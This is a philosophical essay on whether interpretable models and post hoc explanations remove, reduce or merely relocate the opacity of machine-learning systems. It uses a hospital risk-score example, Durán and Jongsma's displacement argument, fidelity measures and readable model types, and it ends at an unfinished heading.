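# Does Interpretable Machine Learning Remove Opacity or Only Move It?

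## What opacity is, and how it might be removed, reduced or moved

A system is opaque to a person who cannot know all the steps or elements that matter to how it reached its output. Philosophers call this epistemic opacity, and its opposite epistemic transparency. They first discussed opacity in computer simulations, such as climate models, but now focus mainly on machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data and nobody writes the rules by hand. Many machine-learning systems are black boxes, meaning that people can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow what happens in between.

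Computer scientists commonly address opacity in two ways. They can build an interpretable model, restricting its form so that people can follow how inputs lead to outputs. Or they can keep the black box and use a separate method to explain its output afterwards, which is called post hoc explanation. Critics, including Durán and Jongsma (2021), argue that such remedies only move the opacity. To judge that claim, we need to know what is opaque and to whom.

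### One score and three people

A hospital might use a computer model to estimate each patient's chance of a heart attack within ten years. The model puts a 62-year-old woman's chance at 18 per cent, and her doctor has to decide whether to prescribe a drug. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, describes medical systems of this general kind, which learn from decades of patient records and whose makers often cannot give reasons for a particular result.

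The doctor has the patient's record and the model's score. He does not know which entries raised the score, so he cannot tell whether it already reflects the family history that worries him. The developer can see every number in the program and repeat the calculation, but cannot state the rule that those numbers amount to. The developer also may not know how staff filled in the records, where a blood test that nobody ordered may look the same as a normal result. The patient may not know which facts about her went into the model, whether any of them are wrong, or that the hospital used a model.

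A model, in this setting, is a mathematical function that takes a description of a case and returns an output. Each variable in the description, such as age or blood pressure, is a feature, and the whole set of variables is the model's representation of the case. The plainest kind of model is a weighted sum:

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here the x's are the features and the b's are fixed numbers. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) uses this formula as its example of a model that people can read, because they can take each variable's effect directly from it. Suppose a hospital's formula gives 2 points for each full decade of age past 40, 3 for smoking and 4 for diabetes. A 62-year-old smoker without diabetes gets 7 points. Her doctor can calculate this score and can also see that the formula doesn't include family history.

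A neural network consists of layers of units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results, and passes the total through a function that works as a kind of threshold. The output goes to the neurons in the next layer. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes training as a process in which a learning algorithm starts from some initial weights, compares the network's outputs with the true answers in the training data, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Researchers then test the network on data they held back. No one chooses the individual weights. People can inspect all of them, though there are sometimes billions, and Duede grants that such a network is fully transparent in a mathematical sense. But people lack a way to read the weights as statements about patients,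 or about whatever else the network deals with.

### Humphreys's definition

Most of the literature cites a definition of opacity by the philosopher Paul Humphreys. In his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves*, he described the path from a simulation's initial state to its final state as opaque because most of the steps are "not open to direct inspection and verification" (quoted in Doboszewski and Elder, 2026, *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*). Humphreys (2008) gave a more general definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is opaque to an agent at a given time if and only if the agent does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is *essentially* opaque if the agent, given its nature, could never know them all.

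On this definition, opacity is a relation between a process and a person at a particular time, so anyone who calls the heart model opaque needs to say to whom and when. The developer, for example, may find out next month how the hospital recorded missing tests. People can also differ over which parts of a process are "relevant". Humphreys gives the example of a mathematical proof, in which one reader regards a certain step as part of the justification and another finds it so trivial that the proof could do without it. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, adds that people's interests in a model differ, and that often no common standard exists for what they need to know about it. Essential opacity is also relative, because it depends on how much information human beings can take in. Greif reads "essential" as meaning that they have no realistic means of getting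 past that limit.

Read strictly, the definition makes opacity all or nothing, so a process is as opaque to a developer who lacks one relevant fact as to one who lacks a million. Humphreys noticed this and left it to his readers to define partial opacity. Beisbart (2021) treats opacity as a matter of degree. By Greif's account, he counts a process as opaque to the extent that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Anyone who claims that a remedy has reduced opacity needs a graded definition like this one.

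Creel also objects to Humphreys's emphasis on how fast computers work. She points out that a person can study the record of a run after it ends, so the obstacle is the的 size of the computation rather than its speed. Each case in a long computer-aided proof could be readable when printed out, yet checking them all might take more than a lifetime. Following one path from input to output isn't enough either, because the easiest path to follow may be the one that stops at once with an error message. Similarly, a developer who has traced how the hospital's model reached 18 per cent for one patient has learned little about how it will assess the next.

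### What people fail to know, and why

Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what is known about a system. Functional transparency is knowledge of the high-level rules the system uses to turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the data.

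She argues that people can have any of these without the others, and her examples support this. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey knew which function they wanted to compute, but they discovered coding errors that their field had overlooked only when they computed it with two standard software packages and compared the results. Reading code would not have helped the teams who fly telescopes on balloons, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the detectors and corrupt the data. Creel also counts problems with input data under run transparency. Some courts use scores that predict reoffending partly from prior arrests. Where police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, the scores inherit a skew that can't be seen in the algorithm or the code.

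Creel and Duede disagree slightly about how the scheme applies to neural networks. Creel allows that people can know, in a sense, how the code of a smaller network realises the algorithm, but holds that they lack functional transparency. Duede applies Creel's terms to deep networks and argues that they lack structural transparency as well, because nobody can say how the weights put the learned rule into effect. The two seem to differ over how much it matters that people can trace the arithmetic, though being able to do so is of very little use to a doctor.

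Creel leaves out opacity that comes from secrecy or a lack of training, but the sociologist Jenna Burrell's 2016 classification includes both. According to Facchini and Termine's *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, Burrell says a system can be opaque because companies or states keep it secret, because the people concerned lack the technical knowledge to understand it, or because the algorithm operates at too large a scale to understand. The patient in the hospital may face all three problems, and the developer only the last. Publishing the code would deal with secrecy and teaching would deal with ignorance, but neither would make a million weights intelligible. A system can also be secret without being complicated. Doboszewski and Elder cite COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the likelihood of reoffending, as a black box because it is proprietary, although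 its documentation suggests that it is not too complex to follow. These differences fit the conclusion of Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, that the best strategy for transparency varies from case to case.

Machine learning adds a further distinction between what a model does and how it came to do it. Stein and Raidl call it prediction opacity when people do not know which real-world patterns a trained network encodes, and learning opacity when they do not understand how the weights develop during training. Søgaard draws a similar distinction in *On the opacity of deep neural networks* between inference-opacity and training-opacity. A network's designers have full access to its training but still find some of what happens there surprising, so access does not bring understanding in this case. Stein and Raidl attribute this to three properties that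 training shares with complex systems in nature: the result depends on the initial weights, the process feeds back on itself, and it is sensitive to the training data. Because networks learn through these same properties, Stein and Raidl suspect that some of the opacity is irreducible.

The doctor's question about family history is about prediction. A developer might ask why a retrained model now gives smokers lower scores. That question is about learning, and explaining individual scores will not answer it.

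### Levels of abstraction

Two people who both understand a system may understand different things about it. Floridi, in *The Method of Levels of Abstraction*, makes this precise by defining a level of abstraction as a finite, non-empty set of observables. An observable is a variable, together with the set of values it can take and a statement of which feature of the system it stands for. A wine taster uses one set of observables (colour, acidity, length) and a buyer uses another (maker, vintage, price). Neither set is the correct one, since each fits a purpose.

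A poor choice of level can make an orderly system look disorderly. Floridi imagines watching chess but seeing only which file, or column, each piece is on. A rook that moves along its file seems not to move, captures happen for no visible reason, and the game looks almost random. Adding a second view that shows only the ranks, or rows, makes the game ordinary chess again.

More detail does not always reduce opacity. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a huge amount of tape, in which nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature. The developer looking at a neural network's weights is in much the same position. The doctor needs a description in terms of age, smoking and blood pressure, and the variables a network forms in training need not match any of these.

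Facchini and Termine build this into their account of opacity. They argue that a system is opaque to people who have limited access to the levels that suit their background and matter for their purposes. They criticise the common practice in computer science of treating decision trees, rule lists and linear models as transparent in themselves. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations produce a disease will find a decision tree as opaque as a neural network, because neither shows the mechanism. The criticism is fair, but the biologist can at least read how the tree reaches its prediction, and that may be enough for someone who only wants to check the prediction.

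### Telling the three outcomes apart

The two remedies require trust in different things. With an interpretable model, the doctor reads the same formula that produces the score. A post hoc explanation is separate from the black box it describes, so somebody has to establish its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the black box.

A remedy of either kind can have one of three outcomes:

- It removes opacity if it leaves nothing relevant to the purpose for anyone to take on trust.
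- It reduces opacity if what it leaves is smaller, or easier to check, than what people had to trust before.
- It moves opacity if an equal difficulty reappears elsewhere, for example in a different part of the system or with a different person.

Opacity can in principle be removed completely. Scientists often simulate a system because they cannot solve its equations exactly. If mathematicians found exact solutions, Humphreys writes, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. Opacity can also move. Suppose the hospital buys a second program that writes a paragraph of reasons for each score. If nobody can follow how it produces these paragraphs, and nobody has compared them with the heart model's behaviour, the doctor now has two unexplained outputs. If the developer does compare them, by changing the entries a paragraph mentions and checking whether the score changes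 as it should, the opacity shrinks to the cases the tests did not cover.

Almost every remedy leaves people with something they must trust, so this does not by itself prove that opacity has moved. To tell whether it has, one has to compare what the same person must trust before and after the remedy, for the same purpose. The comparison depends on what people can now check, what they must still trust, and who has to supply it. Suppose the hospital replaces its neural network with the points formula.

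| Person | Can now check | Must still trust | Who has to supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | The sum, and whether each feature makes medical sense | That the points suit this hospital's patients | Statisticians who test the formula on past cases |
| Developer | That the code computes the formula | That the records mean what their labels suggest | The staff who fill them in |
| Patient | Her own entries, if the hospital shows them to her | That the formula is a sound basis for treatment | Her doctor |

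The answers depend on what the doctor wants to know. If he wants to know how his patient came to have 7 points, the formula removes the opacity. If he wants to know whether diabetes deserves 4 points and not 2, he has to rely on the statisticians. They can show him how many patients with each score went on to have a heart attack, which is far easier to check than a million weights, so opacity is reduced. But if they took the points from a selection procedure they cannot follow themselves, and have no such figures to show, he is no better able to judge the 4 points than he was the network's weights. Some philosophers would reply that he need not mind, because opacity matters only for certain uses of a model's output.

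## The argument that transparency only displaces opacity

A more radical reply is that the usual remedies for opacity do not work. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend this view for medicine. Their position, which they call computational reliabilism, is that doctors can have good reason to believe a black box's results without seeing how it works, provided there is enough evidence that it is reliable. Part of their case is the displacement argument, which says that a device that makes a model transparent is itself opaque, so the problem has only moved. They give two versions of this argument.

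### The argument step by step

The first version of the argument starts with a black box, A, such as a program that classifies skin cancers from images. P is an "interpretable predictor", a separate algorithm meant to show which variables and relations are responsible for A's output. S is a person who relies on P, such as a dermatologist.

Durán and Jongsma write P as a set of procedures, p₁ to pₙ. Each procedure describes specific relations among the variables and functions in A, and each entails A's results. For the skin cancer program, P would contain procedures that relate the size, shape and colour of a mole to outputs such as "melanoma". *Beyond Transparency* (Durán 2026) gives LIME, a program that fits a simple model to a black box near one case, as a real example of P.

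The argument then runs as follows:

1. A is opaque to S. If someone halted the program halfway, S could not account for its state at that moment, work out what state it had been in before, or predict the next one.
2. S looks at what P produces, such as a decision tree or a heatmap (a picture that marks the parts of an image that counted), and concludes that P shows how A works.
3. S needs a reason for this conclusion, and the tree or heatmap does not supply one. It could look just as convincing if P had ignored relevant variables or grouped the cases in a biased way.
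4. For all S knows, therefore, P is as opaque as A.
5. S is justified in believing that A is transparent only if P is transparent too.
6. The question has therefore shifted from the opacity of A to the opacity of P.

Step 3 is the most persuasive. A clear picture tends to produce confidence whether or not it is accurate, and Durán and Jongsma are right that S's confidence is not evidence about A. The argument depends mainly on step 5, which turns the need for a reason into a need for transparency.

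Durán and Jongsma see some value in P, since they count transparency among the indicators that a system is reliable and even call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. This fits badly with the strongest reading of their argument, on which P gives S no reason to believe anything about A. If that were true, P could not add to the evidence that A is reliable. Their claim is easier to defend if it means that P's output alone gives S too little evidence about A.

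### From the code to its functions

In the second version, Durán and Jongsma respond to Jenna Burrell, who had proposed that auditors examine an algorithm's code and, more importantly, its functioning. They argue that nobody can survey an AI system in this way. Auditors could instead work at the level of the system's functions and report in those terms how it obtained some of its results. But Durán and Jongsma write that this gives nobody a reason to trust the results and only "displaces the problem to a higher level of analysis".

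Suppose an auditor reports that one group of units in the hospital's heart network estimates the state of the patient's arteries and another group adjusts the estimate for age. The doctor can follow the report, but it condenses an enormous number of multiplications into two sentences, and he cannot tell whether it does so correctly. He now has to trust the auditor's description as well as the network.

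Durán and Jongsma offer little more support for this version, and another passage in their article weakens it. They point out that programmers constantly work at levels that hide detail. Someone who designs a program to display blood results need not know whether the computer stores the haemoglobin value as an integer or in some other form. Durán and Jongsma treat this as a source of opacity, but it is harmless because the figure on the screen should be the same however the computer stores it, and anyone can compare it with the laboratory's figure.

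A description of the heart network in terms of functions would be harmless on the same condition. The auditor could alter the units that supposedly estimate the state of the arteries and see whether the scores change as the description implies. Moving to a higher level is not harmful in itself, and Floridi's account of levels suggests that it may be the only level useful to the doctor. But the doctor lacks evidence connecting the description to the network.

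### Understanding P and trusting its link to A

In *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (2023), the philosopher Stefan Buijsman distinguishes two worries the argument might express. The first is that the tool P is hard to understand, so that nobody can say why it produced one heatmap and not another. The second is about fidelity, because people might understand how P generates its explanations and still doubt that these describe A correctly. Buijsman thinks Durán and Jongsma have the second worry in mind, partly because explanation tools often involve no machine learning and so are generally not opaque themselves.

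Their text supports him only in part. The faults they imagine in P, such as ignoring relevant variables, are faults of fidelity. Yet they conclude that P must be "sanctioned as transparent too", and that is a demand about understanding. The two come apart easily. Suppose the developer of the heart network offers the doctor this rule as an account of how the network sorts patients:

- If the patient is over 60 and smokes, the risk is high.
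- Otherwise, if the patient has diabetes, the risk is high.
- Otherwise, the risk is low.

The developer tests the rule on 500 patients whose records weren't used to write it, and it agrees with the network on 480. The doctor understands the rule completely and can apply it in his head. But the rule may still be wrong about how the network reaches its answers. Perhaps the network has learned to check whether the record contains a certain blood test, which the hospital's doctors usually order for older smokers and for diabetics. A healthy 45-year-old who had the test for an insurance medical would then get "high" from the network and "low" from the rule.

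On Durán and Jongsma's definition, P's procedures must both describe relations inside A and entail A's results. The three-line rule yields the right result for 96 per cent of the patients but describes nothing inside the network. The rule is already fully transparent, so making it more transparent would not expose the mistake. *Pragmatist Intelligence* (2024) illustrates the same gap with a person who walks quietly through a cemetery. An observer may think the person is following a rule of reverence, but the person has a sore throat and has never heard of the rule. Zerilli writes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that explanations of deep networks are often interpretable without resting on a fuller account that is faithful to the network's computation.

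Conversely, the developer's tests might show that the reasons given by the hospital's second program are nearly always right, even if nobody can follow how it writes them. The doctor has to understand the paragraph he receives, but not how the program wrote it.

So the transparency of P does not settle whether P is right about A, and step 5 is false as it stands. S needs a reason to believe that P matches A, and P's transparency is not enough to provide that reason and is not always required for it. Durán comes closer to this in his 2026 restatement, where he writes that a defender of transparency must show the path by which the algorithm reached its output, and that S must also have reasons to believe that this was the actual path. This demand for evidence is fair, but nothing in the argument shows that the evidence must be as hard to obtain as an understanding of A.

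### When the model is its own explanation

The displacement argument applies only when there is a black box and something separate meant to reveal it. If the hospital uses the points formula, there is nothing separate, because the formula the doctor reads is the one that produces the score. He may wonder whether the programmer typed it in correctly, but he can check by adding up the points himself.

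Durán and Jongsma do not really dispute this. They contrast black boxes with algorithms that follow well understood rules, such as Boolean decision rules, which combine simple conditions with "and" and "or". They do object to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's proposal that medicine use interpretable models in place of black boxes. They argue that such models might defeat the purpose of AI, which they take to be handling very large amounts of data quickly and reliably. Whether readable models can do that is an important question about performance, but it does not support the claim that their transparency rests on another opaque process, so the displacement argument does not rule out this remedy.

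Durán has since added an objection that does apply to readable models. In 2016 two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal", and reported an accuracy of about 95 per cent. Durán argues that it would be circular to justify the network's classifications by citing the functions that computed them. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and tracing how the network measures the distance between the eyes would not make that distance evidence of crime.

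The same holds for the points formula, since knowing the formula doesn't show that diabetes deserves its 4 points. But Durán has changed the question from how A reached its output to whether that output is correct, and only the first question concerns opacity as defined above. Knowing how a model works can also help us judge whether its output is correct, even if it can't settle the matter. Anyone who learned that the classifier relied on the curve of a person's mouth would have a strong reason to reject its classifications. Durán acknowledges in a footnote that a defender of post hoc explanation could make a similar argument.

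### Whether a regress follows

Durán and Jongsma (2021) called the displacement argument "the algorithm regress" in *Response to our reviewers*, their reply to several commentators who had criticised their article. A regress would need more than the single shift from A to P. Every P would have to be made transparent, and only another P could do it, so S would need P₂ to reveal P₁, P₃ to reveal P₂, and so on without end.

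Buijsman agrees that this would happen if every explanation tool were a black box, but not every tool is one. The series stops at the first P that people can read for themselves. He also sees no reason in principle to expect a regress over fidelity, in which each check on an explanation would need a further method to check it. His best case is counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to the input that would have altered the output. If the doctor is told that his patient's score would have fallen below 10 per cent had she not smoked, anyone with access to the model can test this by changing that entry and running the model again. Whether a smaller change would have done the same depends on how the tool measures the size of a change, but its makers can state that measure openly.

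Buijsman similarly argues that heatmaps correctly represent part of what the algorithm does, although they leave out why an area mattered. A highlighted shovel, for example, may have counted because of its colour, its shape or a more complex combination. He is probably too generous, because a heatmap is correct about the important areas only if the method that produced it finds them, and *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) cites recent reviews of how explanation methods perform as grounds for scepticism. Still, one kind of explanation that people can check directly is enough to show that no regress is inevitable.

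Even an endless series of questions need not undermine an explanation. Lipton's *What Good Is an Explanation?* discusses the child who answers every explanation with another "why?". The same side of the moon always faces the earth because the moon spins once on its axis in the time it takes to orbit the earth. That is a good explanation even for someone who doesn't know why the two periods are equal. If explanations had to be explained before they could explain anything, nobody would understand anything. By the same reasoning, a rule or a heatmap can explain A's output to S even though S cannot explain how P produced the rule or heatmap.

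This doesn't fully answer Durán and Jongsma, because S lacks a *reason to believe* P, and reasons are different. Lipton himself notes that, in one sense of the word, a hypothesis gives a reason to believe something only if there is also a reason to believe the hypothesis. A chain of such reasons does have to end somewhere.

Lipton's discussion also suggests where the regress could end. Some explanations are supported by what they explain. Astronomers explain the red shift in a galaxy's light by the galaxy's moving away, and the red shift is an essential part of their evidence for that motion. Lipton does not consider this circularity vicious. In the same way, P can explain A's outputs while those outputs provide the evidence for P, so no further device is needed to support P. This evidence is weak when rival explanations fit the same outputs. The three-line rule and the blood-test account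 predict the same outputs for most of the hospital's patients, so the developer can only tell them apart by finding cases where their predictions differ, such as the healthy 45-year-old.

Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, bases a different regress on Wittgenstein's remarks about rules. A rule needs an interpretation before anyone can apply it, but the interpretation can only consist of other rules, which need interpreting in turn. Demichelis concludes that the search for the rule by which a network classifies animals as cats or dogs is doomed, and that people can have only partial interpretations of it.

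If this regress did harm, it would do so everywhere, including in the points formula, every hospital guideline and ordinary speech, yet people manage to apply rules all the time. Demichelis holds that the application of a rule exists only in its use, and he calls interpretation a makeshift but useful solution. His argument counts against the hope of a completely unambiguous explanation, but the doctor doesn't need one to find out whether a rule matches a network.

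### Interpretation as a step between explanations

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that neural networks already have explanations and that the difficulty lies in understanding them. One of their examples is an 18-layer network that assesses breast tissue density, an independent risk factor for cancer. Its makers trained and tested it on mammograms from 39,272 women. In clinical use, it agreed with radiologists in 90 per cent of cases when sorting tissue into four categories.

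To explain how a neural network classified an image, someone could list the network's every weight and connection and the image's pixel values, and add that the network assigns each image to the most probable class. The classification then follows by deduction. Philosophers of science have recognised explanations of this form, which derive an event from laws and particular facts, since the 1940s. On this view, a longer explanation is still an explanation, even though it is harder to understand, and whether it is understandable depends partly on the person.

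Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as something people do to an explanation in order to produce another, more understandable one. They call the explanation people start with the interpretandum and the one they end up with the interpretans. The two can be related in several ways:

| Kind of interpretation | How the new explanation relates to the old |
|---|---|
| Total | Every part changes, including what it explains |
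| Partial | At least one part stays the same; often it explains the same thing in a new way |
| Local | It covers only some of the cases that the old one covers |
| Approximate | Its outputs are close to the old ones on some chosen measure |
| Isomorphic | It has the same structure in a more familiar form |

They illustrate the local kind with a network that has learned to return the absolute value of a number, h(x) = |x|. The simpler function f(x) = x gives the same results for positive inputs, so someone who only deals with positive numbers can use it instead, but it is wrong for negative inputs.

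In Durán and Jongsma's argument, S has a heatmap and an unreadable program, with nothing to connect them. According to Erasmus and colleagues, a complete description of A exists from the start, even if nobody can take it in, and P has a definite relation to it. People can often establish that relation without understanding A. One line of algebra shows that |x| = x for positive numbers, and a computer can compare two sets of outputs without anyone reading the weights.

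Erasmus and colleagues count a list of weights as an explanation even though the doctor would learn nothing from it, and they accept that their view allows many bad explanations. This hardly matters for the displacement argument, which uses the complete description only as a standard against which to compare P.

The account also shows why P will seldom be perfect. To turn a network into a decision tree, developers generate inputs, record the network's outputs and train the tree on the pairs. Trees can approximate a neural network to any accuracy, but those that match useful networks tend to be very large. Erasmus and colleagues observe that raising the accuracy removes the understanding gained by approximating. The makers of LIME, whom Demichelis quotes, say that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful without being a complete description of the model. Demichelis compares such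 an explanation to the useless map in Borges's story, which was as large as the empire it showed.

An explanation short enough to read is therefore likely to be wrong about a complicated network in some cases. S needs to know which cases these are and how often they occur.

### What a measurement of fidelity presupposes

The simplest measure of fidelity is a proportion:

fidelity = cases in which P and A give the same output ÷ cases tested

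For the three-line rule, the figure is 480 ÷ 500, or 96 per cent. If the 500 patients are a random sample of those the hospital will see, the true figure very probably lies between 94 and 98 per cent. Someone can work this out without understanding the network or knowing how the developer arrived at the rule. This is the best reply to step 5 because it gives the doctor a reason to rely on P that does not depend on P being transparent. He still has to trust the count, but a second developer could repeat it in an afternoon.

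The count is only possible if someone can run A on cases they choose. A hospital that gets its scores from a company's secret model may not be able to do this, and may have to accept the company's own figure.

It also depends on the tested cases resembling future ones. If the hospital began ordering the blood test for every patient, the network would classify many more of them as high-risk but the rule would not, so the 96 per cent agreement would no longer hold. An average can also hide a group of patients for whom the rule fails. If 18 of the 20 disagreements fell among the 40 patients under 50, the rule would match the network for only 22 of those 40, little better than chance.

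Someone also has to decide what counts as a match. Erasmus and colleagues stress that similarity always depends on first choosing what to compare, and give the squared difference between two outputs as one possible measure. Suppose the hospital prescribes a drug when the risk is above 10 per cent. If P gives 9 per cent where A gives 11, the squared difference is only 4, but the patient's treatment changes. The treatment stays the same if P gives 40 per cent where A gives 60, although the squared difference is 400. Simple agreement can mislead too, since a rule that classifies everybody as low-risk explains nothing, yet has a fidelity of 90 per cent if the network classifies nine patients in ten as low-risk.

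Above all, matching a model's outputs is evidence about what the model does, and the doctor may want to know how it does it. The three-line rule scores 96 per cent on matching the network's outputs, although the network is looking for a blood test in the patient's record. To discover that, the developer would have to think of the blood test first, then add it to some patients' records, change nothing else and see whether the network's scores change.

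Comparing several explanation methods could substitute for such experiments, and *How can we trust opaque systems?* treats agreement among them in comparable contexts as a good sign. The paper warns, however, that all the methods may give the same wrong explanation, so it requires each method to prove robust on its own before its agreement with the others is treated as evidence. If the developer left the blood test off the list of features that the methods may mention, they could all agree on age, smoking and diabetes, and none would name the test.

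## Models simple enough to read

When people read a formula directly, the formula is the model, so nobody has to measure its fidelity. Rudin (2018) builds on this point in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that courts, hospitals and lenders should stop attaching explanations to black boxes and use models that need no separate explanation.

Her main objection to post hoc explanation is that it must be wrong somewhere, since an explanation that matched perfectly would make the black box unnecessary. If an explanation matches in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10, and the person relying on it can't tell which kind of case they have. She concludes that nobody can trust the explanation or the black box. That goes too far, because doctors routinely rely on tests with known error rates, but an interpretable model does avoid the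 problem.

Rudin's practical arguments mostly concern COMPAS, a program American courts use to predict reoffending. COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, so judges have to do that themselves. She suspects that many judges don't know this, but they would see it if they could read the model. COMPAS also needs more than 130 entries for each person. If staff get 1 per cent of entries wrong, about 73 per cent of the forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73).

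She compares COMPAS with a short list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida:

- For a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, for anyone with more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- For everyone else, predict no arrest.

On those data, the list and COMPAS have similar rates of false alarms and missed reoffenders. A defendant can check the list in seconds, and a critic can find faults in it almost as quickly. For example, it predicts arrest for a 22-year-old woman with three prior offences but not for a 19-year-old woman with the same record.

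### Four kinds of readable model

Rudin thinks no single definition of interpretability will suit every field. For data in tables, where each row is a case and each column a variable, four kinds of model are common.

A linear model is the weighted sum introduced earlier, b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ. Raising x₁ by one unit changes the score by b₁, whatever the patient's other values are.

A point-scoring system is a linear model with few terms and whole-number weights, so that people can add it up in their heads:

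points = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ, where each b is a whole number, for example from −10 to 10

Scoring systems are much older than machine learning. One from 1928 for predicting parole violations gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant", and anyone who reads it can see the prejudice. Doctors have written hundreds of scoring systems by hand. Algorithms can now choose the points by searching for the whole numbers that best fit past cases, with a penalty for each variable used. Developers can also round the weights of an ordinary linear model, but Rudin reports that this tends to give less accurate scores.

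The hospital's formula (2 points per full decade past 40, 3 for smoking, 4 for diabetes) is a scoring system. Suppose the statisticians convert points into a ten-year risk like this:

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(5 − 0.5 × points))

For the 62-year-old smoker without diabetes, the doctor calculates:

points = (2 × 2) + (3 × 1) + (4 × 0) = 7

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^1.5) ≈ 18 per cent

If he changes the smoking entry to "no" and leaves the rest alone, he gets:

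points = (2 × 2) + (3 × 0) + (4 × 0) = 4

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^3) ≈ 5 per cent

This takes her below the hospital's 10 per cent threshold for the drug, so the doctor knows that her treatment depends on the smoking entry and that he should check it. He also has to read the conversion from points to risk, because the 3 points for smoking add a different amount of risk depending on the patient's other points. Smoking raises this patient's risk from 5 to 18 per cent, and would raise it from 27 to 62 per cent if she had diabetes.

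A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one variable, and gives the same output to everyone who ends up in the same group:

f(x) = c₁ · I(x in R₁) + c₂ · I(x in R₂) + … + cₘ · I(x in Rₘ)

The R's are the groups and the c's are their outputs. I equals 1 if the patient belongs to the group and 0 if not, so only one term counts. To build a tree, an algorithm tries every variable and every cut-off, keeps the split that reduces the error most, and repeats this within each group. It then prunes branches that add little. A small tree for the hospital might first split patients by whether they are over 60, then split the older ones by whether they smoke and the younger ones by whether they have diabetes. A reader can follow one patient's path and list the conditions that led to her output.

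A generalized additive model, or GAM, replaces each weight in a linear model with a curve:

g(y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here y is the predicted value, and each f is a function of one variable. The function g links the sum to the prediction, much as the hospital's conversion links points to risk. A GAM might show that risk hardly changes with blood pressure up to 130 and climbs steeply after that. A reader can plot each curve, find the patient's position on it and add up the heights. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) points out that every scoring system is a linear model and every linear model is a GAM.

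### Reading a formula and reading a tree

People understand linear models and trees in different ways. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, finds that they grasp a linear model through its formula and can generalise from one case to all the others. Once the doctor has seen that not smoking would lower one patient's score by 3 points, he knows it would do the same for any other smoker. He can't reason like this about a tree. In the hospital's small tree, smoking changes the output only for patients over 60. To understand the tree, he has to follow its splits from the top and look at the output for each group of patients.

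Räz looked for a mathematical property that makes both linear models and decision trees readable and didn't find one. For continuous variables such as age, the only functions that both can express are those that give everyone the same output. Trees are also much more prone to overfitting than linear models. A tree that keeps growing can fit any finite set of data perfectly, including its noise, so only small trees are readable.

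More general models are harder to read. A GAM keeps the variables separate but lets the effect of each one vary with its value, so an extra year of age may matter at 70 but not at 45, and the reader needs a graph instead of a single number. Multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS) use simpler pieces but let variables interact. One piece might be max(0, age − 60), which is zero up to the age of 60 and then counts the years after that. Multiplying this by max(0, blood pressure − 140) gives a term that matters only for older patients with high blood pressure. People can plot a two-variable term as a surface, but they can't plot a four-variable term this way. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes work in which two-variable terms made GAMs substantially more accurate while leaving them readable.

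Räz concludes that models become harder to read as they take more inputs, grow larger, use more irregular curves or combine variables in more complicated ways. Neural networks are hard to read in all four respects. He doesn't think anyone can merge the four factors into a single scale. A decision tree with four questions in a row combines four variables at once, which would be unreadable in a formula, but people can read the tree because each question has only two answers.

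### When a simple kind of model is too big

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton (not the philosopher Lipton discussed earlier), gives two tests for whether a model is transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and weights in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation.

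The hospital's points formula passes both tests. A linear model with 5,000 terms fails the simulatability test, because at five seconds a term the doctor would need about seven hours for one patient. Its parts are also harder to explain than they look. Each weight gives the effect of one variable while the other 4,999 stay the same, and there may be no two patients who differ in only that variable.

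A tree that is 20 questions deep can sort patients into more than a million groups (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). A doctor can still follow a single patient through it by answering 20 questions, but nobody can take in the whole tree. A question near the bottom, such as "is her diastolic pressure over 150?", makes sense on its own, but it applies only to patients with one particular series of answers to the questions above it, and those patients are hard to describe in plain words.

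Zachary Lipton distinguishes the size of a model from the work needed to get one output. Rudin sees an advantage in this difference, because a lender could have hundreds of reasons for refusing loans and still show each rejected applicant the one short reason that applied to her. That may be all the applicant needs, but a regulator who wants to know whether the lender treats people fairly would have to read all of them.

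Zachary Lipton concludes that neither linear models nor trees are interpretable in themselves, and that a compact neural network can be more transparent than a very large linear model or tree. Räz accepts most of this but replies that every kind of model gets harder to read as it grows, which is a reason to speak of degrees of interpretability. In practice, researchers set a limit on size. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) allowed their trees no more than six questions in a row, so each tree could sort cases into at most 64 groups.

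### How hard it is to answer "why"

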